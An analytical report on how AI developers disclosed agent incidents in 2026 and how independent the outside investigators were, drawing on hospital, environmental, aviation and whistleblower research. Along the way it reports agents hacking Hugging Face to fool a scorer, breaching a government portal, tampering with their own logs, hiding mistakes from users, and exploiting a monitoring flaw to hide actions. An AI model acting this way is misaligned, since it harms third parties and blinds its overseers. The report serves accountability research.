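The table measures delay from the date the developer knew of the incident to the date it published its report, except where the press reported the incident first and the developer did not then publish a report.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Developer published | Delay | First made public by | Later corrections or additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
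| OpenAI: intruder in its internal systems | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not before the press did | About 15 months, to the press report | The New York Times, July 2024 | None known |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | Hugging Face, 16 July, without knowing whose model it was | Updates on 28 and 29 July, full report on 26 August |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | Probably 21 June | 5 September | 76 days | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | None known |
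| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | About 23 September | About 6 weeks | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | Government documents of 23 November added dates |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer 2026 | Not public | About 25 September | Unknown | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI: six cases of misalignment | October 2025 to July 2026 | 16 April to 9 August 2026 | 16 September | 38 to 153 days | OpenAI | None known |
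| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Anthropic | Correction on 3 August |
| Meta: misaligned model | No date given | No date given | 2026 | Unknown | Meta | None known |

The entry for Meta is based on a remark in The Indian Express that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents "months after the fact". Without dates, it is unclear whether Meta was slow to discover its incident or to publish it.

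The Hugging Face row has the shortest delay and the most additions, and the two are connected. OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July and described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also said the models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services, and mentioned "a few accounts" from other evaluations without describing them. A company that waits until it has every fact will publish late, so additions of this kind are an acceptable result of publishing quickly.

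The July post does not mention the Artifactory compromise that responders had found on 5 July. This omission is harder to attribute to haste, although the people who wrote the post may not yet have seen the connection.

#### The German wiki

OpenAI's September statement did not say when the company had learned of the posts on the wiki, so any delay in disclosing them has to be inferred. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki on 21 June, much as a person would, and that the agents stopped editing the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI staff found the posts and shut the agents down, though it does not show how senior those staff were.

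Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial, as Nolan reports it, does not address what the employees said about executives. Neither claim has public proof.

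OpenAI may have told a regulator about the wiki before it told the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, but it would not say when. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. If he is right, OpenAI had still not told the public about the wiki when two members of Congress asked directly about incidents like it, and it continued to withhold it afterwards.

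#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on a public website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's health insurance program. It read non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

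Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament show that both OpenAI and the government contributed to that delay. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI therefore accounts for the first 29 days of the delay, and the government for most of the 13 days between the email and the announcement.

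Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the breach and points out that OpenAI left the case out of the six reports it published on 16 September. It was reasonable to leave it out that week, because the Australian agency had begun checking the vulnerability only on 14 September and an announcement could have drawn attackers to a portal that was still open. But this does not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to email the agency. According to Albanese, Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

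#### The six cases and the 2023 intrusion

According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered one of its six cases on 16 April, three on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August. The delays to 16 September ranged from 38 to 153 days, with a median of 114. OpenAI had already made one of the May cases public in August, which concerned messages that agents left for each other in Artifactory. OpenAI's new targets of 6 and 12 business days for simpler cases would be a large improvement if it meets them.

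One of the six reports includes data on how often a behavior occurred, which incident reports usually lack. When some models in training summarized their work so they could continue it, they included instructions to themselves to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These rates let readers judge how common the behavior was, which individual examples would not show.

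The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI took the longest to become public, and it might have stayed secret if two people familiar with the matter had not described it to the press. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 that a hacker had got in, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no data about users or partners and had no links to a foreign government.

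### Counting the unprompted disclosures

Excluding Meta's, the table contains 14 incidents if each of OpenAI's six cases and Anthropic's three break-ins counts separately. Developers published eight of the 14 unprompted, including all three of Anthropic's and five of OpenAI's six. Someone other than the developer first disclosed four: the 2023 intrusion, the Hugging Face intrusion, the wiki and the Medicare breach. It is unclear whether the remaining two disclosures were unprompted. OpenAI disclosed the Artifactory messages only after the Hugging Face intrusion had drawn close attention to its agents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' probing of US government websites, but that disclosure came about two days after Albanese's announcement, when journalists were already looking for similar cases.

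The share of disclosures that were unprompted depends on the counting method. It falls from 57 percent to 29 percent (two of seven) if each announcement counts once, however many incidents it covers. If a private warning to the victim is enough, the Medicare breach also counts as unprompted, since OpenAI told the agency about a break-in the agency had not noticed.

Selection is a more serious problem, because any such count includes only incidents that someone has made public. If the developers had hidden ten more incidents, the table would look the same, but the true share of unprompted disclosures would be 8 of 24, or one third.

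Delays are subject to a similar bias. A long delay enters the record only when it ends, so the most recent months will always look better than they were. Someone who compiled this table on 31 August 2026 would have found a delay of one day for the Hugging Face intrusion and six days for Anthropic's break-ins. By then OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach and all six of the cases it published in September, and very probably about the wiki.

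Koch and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under voluntary rules any developer "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". The wiki and the 2023 intrusion support this claim, but the three writers work with AI whistleblowers and leave out the disclosures that count against their argument.

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest of these. OpenAI's announcement had led Anthropic to search its records, but nobody was about to expose what it found. Its models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic still reported that one model had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs in which the model attacked that company, it recognized that the system was real and continued. Another model published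 a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic also described these events flatteringly, as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but it published enough detail for readers to disagree.

OpenAI also volunteered facts that outsiders could not have known. Its August report described how agents had attacked the company's own infrastructure on 19 July and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the service where it stores them. The attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI said it included it to give a more complete account.

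Still, the incidents that OpenAI published unprompted were mostly less serious than the ones others exposed. The five it published involved training runs and research models, and as far as is known they did little harm to outsiders. The four that others exposed were an intrusion into OpenAI, a break-in at another company, a takeover of someone else's website and a breach of a government system. Four incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers have found a similar one in industries with far more data.

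### Hospitals, polluters and hacked companies

The best measurement of completeness comes from American hospitals. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services could check hospitals' incident reports against an earlier study, in which physicians had reviewed the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identified cases where care had harmed the patient. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general asked 189 hospitals whether their staff had reported 293 of these cases to the hospital's own incident system.

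Staff had reported an estimated 14 percent of the events, and patients had died in some of the unreported ones. For roughly 60 percent of all the events, administrators said that staff had not considered them reportable. For another quarter, staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time.

The study measured what staff told their hospitals, not what hospitals told the public, so its 14 percent figure cannot be applied to AI developers. Its more useful finding is that when staff did not report an event, it was usually because they did not see it as an incident. OpenAI's reason for not disclosing the wiki was similar, since it had not seen the posts as a security incident. A developer can therefore be honest about every incident its leaders know of and still publish a small fraction of the total.

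Environmental law offers evidence on which violations companies choose to disclose. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that meets every condition can avoid the punitive part of the fine entirely. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations disclosed under this policy with those in the agency's ordinary enforcement cases. The disclosed violations were typically minor and often concerned paperwork, such as a missing report. The agency had cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success, but that number did not reflect how minor most of the violations were.

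Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favorable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They compared facilities that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not. The facilities that reported later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. The EPA also inspected them less afterwards, and Toffel and Short judged that this leniency was deserved.

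The two findings are compatible, because a company that admits to a missing report may be trying hard to obey the law even if its admissions are a poor guide to its worst violations. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's six reports are decent evidence that its safety staff look for problems and want to publish them, but much weaker evidence that the company has no worse incidents to report.

Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Many of the disclosures that the EPA counted as voluntary thus came from companies with a recent reason to expect trouble. The same explanation fits OpenAI, which promised its framework the day after Reuters exposed the wiki, and Anthropic, which searched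 its records the week OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Cyberattacks are the closest comparison to AI incidents, because outsiders often cannot see them. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld but others later discovered. A company's share price fell by about 0.7 percent in the month it disclosed an attack, but by about 3.6 percent in the month someone else discovered one it had withheld. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more serious attacks. They estimated from these price changes that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that it has happened.

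Investors may also have been punishing the companies for their secrecy, which would make the withheld attacks look more serious than they were. The researchers could study only the withheld attacks that someone eventually found. Those that stay hidden are probably smaller on average, so the gap in severity between all withheld and all disclosed attacks may be narrower than 3.6 against 0.7. Even so, the result matches the theory that companies can get away with silence when nobody suspects anything. OpenAI spoke within a day about the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim had already announced, but took months to disclose cases that hardly anyone could have suspected.

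### Southwest Airlines

Aviation regulators have run voluntary disclosure programs for decades. One case shows how a prompt disclosure can still mislead. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. Under the FAA's program, an airline could avoid a fine if it stopped a violation immediately and reported it before the agency found it.

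According to the FAA, Southwest had flown the planes on 59,791 flights without the inspections, and it kept flying them for another 1,451 flights in the nine days from 15 March, after it had discovered the problem. When mechanics inspected the planes, they found cracks in several. An FAA supervisor knew that the planes were still flying but accepted Southwest's disclosure anyway.

Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected inside the agency without success. They took their evidence to the Office of Special Counsel and to Congress, and testified at a House hearing in April 2008. Boutris told the committee that he had been raising concerns about Southwest's maintenance records for years. The FAA had once removed him from oversight of the airline for some months after an anonymous complaint about him. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the month before the hearing,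 while the congressional inquiry was under way, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

Southwest reported the event within days but omitted one material fact, that the planes were still flying. Its disclosure would still have scored well on the two measures used here. The inspectors' account concerned the same planes and missed inspections, so a rule against repeating a published incident might have applied to it. Yet their account exposed both the danger to passengers and the failure of the program meant to deal with that danger.

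The inspectors worked for the regulator and had legal access to the airline's maintenance records. An outsider who had read only the disclosure would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Another aviation program has a much better record. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

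The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and dangers. NASA removes the names and issues warnings about hazards that airlines, airports or manufacturers can fix. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported it within 10 days.

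Completeness has been hard to measure even in aviation, which has a long habit of reporting. NASA's reporting system is valuable for finding hazards, but NASA warns against using it to measure how often they occur, because people choose what to report. To get a second source of data, NASA interviewed thousands of pilots by telephone between 2001 and 2004 about the dangerous events they had seen. In 2007 it refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines, and it relented only after Congress and the press protested. Reviewers from the National Academies later judged the survey too flawed to produce reliable rates.

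Several of the conditions that make NASA's reporting system for pilots work are missing at AI developers. NASA neither employs nor regulates the pilots who report to it, whereas an OpenAI employee who flags a case under the company's framework sends it to colleagues, who decide whether to make it public. No American agency collects such reports from AI employees, and no regulator has promised to waive penalties for those who report their own mistakes.

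Confidentiality is also harder to achieve at AI developers than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made it, because thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart. But only a handful of people may have run a particular test on an unreleased model, so describing the test could identify them even if their names are removed. A recipient could reduce this risk by combining reports from several developers before publishing, though the published information would come later and be less specific.

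Airlines also face much heavier scrutiny. A crash is impossible to hide, and federal investigators examine the wreckage whatever the airline has said. Confidential reports supplement that evidence. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a training run, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, which outsiders see only if the developer shares them or a court or regulator orders it to.

Airlines could learn from each other's near misses because they flew similar planes into the same airports. AI developers meet a similar condition, since they run similar tests on similar models, sometimes with the same contractors. Two days after OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began its own search and found three break-ins that it and the contractor running the tests had missed for up to three months. Two of the affected organizations then learned that someone had been inside their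 systems. They probably would not have found out that week if OpenAI had not disclosed the intrusion.

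## What makes a report independent of the developer

Readers of Anthropic's account of its three break-ins have to trust that the company searched its own records well. An outside investigator could check, but her report would add little if Anthropic had chosen what she looked at and edited what she wrote. A report is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer cannot decide what it covers or what it concludes. Five questions help to judge this:

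- **Who chooses the subject?** A developer that sets the questions can keep its managers' decisions out of a report without changing a single finding.
- **Who controls access?** Investigators can draw conclusions only from the records they see and the people they meet.
- **Who pays?** An author who hopes for the developer's money next year has a reason to be gentle this year.
- **Who may delete findings?** It also matters whether the author can tell readers that something is missing.
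- **Who can end the arrangement?** Investigators may soften a report if they need the developer to invite them back.

A report can be independent in one of these ways and not in others. An independent report can also be wrong, since an outsider may misread a log that an engineer at the company would understand.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation, according to Hindustan Times. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

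OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to investigate, but nearly every record the three investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI requested one of these, which was whether the design of the ExploitGym exercises had contributed to the incident. The design probably did contribute, because the designers estimate that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way. But the question also shifts some attention from OpenAI's safeguards to the test.

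The agreement did not cover how well those safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, whether the incident was part of a pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated it. METR had wanted a broader investigation, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought a full inquiry should trace such behavior to its causes in training and could take weeks or months. None of the seven questions was about what employees had told executives, so the investigators had no reason to look for the emails that The New York Times reported in September.

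OpenAI also controlled access. The investigators could not search its systems themselves or run the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It selected these by whether the agent had used the main message board.

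Greenblatt and his colleagues then tested whether they were missing any agents' transcripts. They picked 100 of the board's messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Evaluators who depend on a company for records can use checks like this to find out whether it has withheld any.

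Payment raises fewer doubts because METR does not accept compensation for this kind of work, though developers give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). The free use was worth about $400,000 in this case. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that its accounts of the transcripts were deliberately false.

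OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. The investigators were free to tell readers about important removals, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI could also have ended the work after the first visit, when the investigators had seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

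#### What the investigators found

The outside investigators examined the agents' behavior in more depth than OpenAI did. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by models. The outside report lets readers see agents decide to join an attack they recognized as out of bounds.

The two reports also give different impressions of why the agents attacked. According to Axios, OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their exercises. The outside investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove success in any exercise. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far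 as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Both accounts can be true, but an agent that tries to hide its cheating is more worrying than one that is merely too persistent.

At least 20 percent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 percent succeeded on a small scale, for example by making the record show one command when they had run another. Anyone reconstructing an incident from logs, including the developer, has to consider that agents may have altered them.

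Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack with an earlier belief that one or two were responsible. That probably confuses agents with models, since OpenAI had said in July that two models were involved, and hundreds of agents can run on one model.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more events than the outside assessment. It includes the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, during which another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Where the two reports agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because both rely on OpenAI's logs. OpenAI also acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis, although the investigators did not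 see OpenAI's report before publication.

### Later agreements with evaluators

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in a separate pilot. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that could not leave the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact.

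METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had no right to disclose redactions independently, so readers cannot tell how much the missing findings matter. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the flaws secret until it had fixed them. It says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

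Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

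Readers learned that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speedup of more than twofold plausible in the private version. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who had read both versions could have pointed out the same difference, but would have risked breaching their confidentiality agreement.

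In October Anthropic gave METR broader terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish their own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. It can request removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and model architecture. METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

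Two of these exceptions could matter a great deal. If a new architecture lets a model reason without writing its thoughts down, METR could measure the effect but might not be able to explain the cause. The exception for legal privilege matters more for incident reports, because companies often have lawyers run their internal investigations. Notes of what a manager told those lawyers about a warning could be privileged, although the original warning usually would not be.

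Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. A bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave, but METR has access only because Anthropic allows it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce less access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

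Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If the investigators of that incident had worked under the same terms, they could have told the board what the model had done, but not the public.

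The other three agreements vary in how much independence they allow. METR will set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information for being unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report primarily to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work.

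### Public traces, regulators and auditors

The researchers who found agents' posts on the German wiki did not need OpenAI's permission. They chose the subject and worked from what the agents had left on someone else's website, and OpenAI could neither dismiss them nor edit their findings. Their method works only where agents leave public traces, and it reveals little about a company's decisions. They could count the posts but could not see the agents' private reasoning or OpenAI's internal messages.

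Regulators choose their own subjects, and they can demand records that a company would rather withhold. When they receive a confidential report, however, they may start with only the company's version of events, and the law may prevent them from publishing the report. They can also become too close to the companies they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

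A reader commenting on an online copy of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked AI companies to allow the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes them from its analysis of the cause. No American agency investigates AI incidents in this way.

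President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" and presents its November agreements as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

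A company that chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, gives the auditor a reason to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

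The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI company's safeguards. But the signatories of the accord could copy the design cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

The table applies the five questions to these sources and to insiders.

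| Source | Chooses the subject | Controls access | Pays | Can delete findings | Can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, if the information is not public | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | METR | Anthropic, which gives broad access | No fee | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Anthropic |
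| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, by agreement | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Wiki researchers | The researchers | Whoever runs the website | No known payment from OpenAI | Not OpenAI | Not OpenAI |
| Regulator | The regulator, within its powers | The regulator, if courts support it | The public | Not the developer, though the law may require secrecy | The government |
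| Company-paid auditor | Usually the auditor and the company | The company | The company | Depends on the contract | The company, often by not renewing |
| Current employee | The employee | The employer | The employer | Not the employer, though it may sue | The employer, by dismissal |

### What studies of whistleblowers show

Employees depend on the developer more than any evaluator does. It pays their salaries, and many own shares whose value could fall if they reveal something damaging. An employee who criticizes the company therefore usually has more to lose than an evaluator who does. She is less likely to be speaking for money, though she may still be wrong.

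*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By its count, employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where employees can often win an award under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

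These percentages do not apply directly to AI developers, because the study covers only financial fraud that someone eventually exposed. Evaluators may also do better at finding misbehavior by agents than auditors do at finding fraud, because they can search thousands of transcripts with software. The explanation for employees' success applies better to AI developers. Employees come across wrongdoing in their ordinary work, whereas auditors and regulators have to look for it. This is especially true of managers' decisions, which do not appear in an agent's transcript.

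In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of nearly two million reports made inside more than 1,000 listed American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over the following three years.

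The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. But the result is still a good reason not to treat few hotline reports as a sign of safety. This probably applies to AI developers too, but it applies less to their employees' most technical warnings, because many reports in ordinary companies concern personnel matters. An internal report also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations (OpenAI).

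Whistleblowers are often wrong, or at least unable to prove what they say. NAVEX, the company whose reporting systems Stubben and Welch studied, has found in recent years that a typical client substantiates somewhat more than 40 percent of the reports it investigates. Some of the other reports may also have been true, because evidence can be missing and the company itself decides what counts as proof. Still, a journalist or regulator should not assume that an insider's claim is true just because she took a risk to make it.

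AI developers have not published comparable figures. No one has published a representative survey of their employees showing how often they see something dangerous, how often they report it and how often they turn out to be right.

### Why evaluators need employees who are free to talk

Evaluators can read more of agents' private reasoning than most employees have time to, and more than any regulator has so far. Researchers who follow public traces can find incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet. A regulator can compel several companies to answer the same question and compare their answers. An auditor who returns every year can see whether a company keeps its promises. Employees may know that someone gave a warning, who received it and what the reply was.

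Evaluators need some of that knowledge to decide what to ask for. The Hugging Face investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. The investigators could not pursue that explanation because it was out of scope, but they reported it.

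Employees at OpenAI may find it harder to volunteer such information under the November agreements. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots."

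OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has some reason for caution, since one employee's remark may be mistaken or reveal another company's secrets. A careful evaluator would want to confirm the remark anyway, and can do so without telling the employer who made it. An employee who knows that OpenAI will learn she approached an evaluator has to weigh the risk to her job before she says anything, and the October dismissals will probably make her more cautious.

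Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants Apollo to know that her director dismissed a warning about monitoring. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it with her. Even if she is on the list, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest to what she says, or independent proof of it, before publishing it, and the best proof may be an email or Slack message that Apollo cannot see. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

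An engineer at Anthropic could more easily tell METR about the warning, because the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR could ask to see the email and publish an account of it, unless the email fell into a category that Anthropic can remove.

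## Should a published report limit later reports by employees?

An engineer who wants to tell METR or a regulator about an ignored warning may hear from her employer that its incident report has already dealt with the matter. Lawmakers and companies could treat that reply in four ways:

- **Complete bar.** Once the company has published, employees may not report on the incident to anyone outside it, even to add or correct facts.
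- **Newness requirement.** Employees have protection only for information that the company has not published.
- **No effect.** Employees have the same protection as if the company had published nothing.
- **Guided reporting.** Employees keep the same protection, but whoever receives a report asks what the published account leaves out or gets wrong.

A complete bar on later reports is a hypothetical position, since nobody quoted in the coverage of OpenAI's October dismissals argues for one. OpenAI's own Raising Concerns Policy lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company, and it does not require their information to be new. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer quoted by Nolan, came closest to defending a limit when he doubted that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups. But his doubt was about who receives the information, and it would apply equally if the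 company had published nothing.

American judges once defended a requirement that federal employees' disclosures contain new information, but no one in the AI dispute has proposed reviving it. Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act come closest to the "no effect" position, since the bill has no such requirement. Legal 500 lists the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project among them. It also quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor, who said that people who identify potential threats must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation". His remark was general and did not address incidents that a company had already described. Guided reporting is also a constructed position, though it resembles what good investigators do with witnesses.

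### The case for a limit

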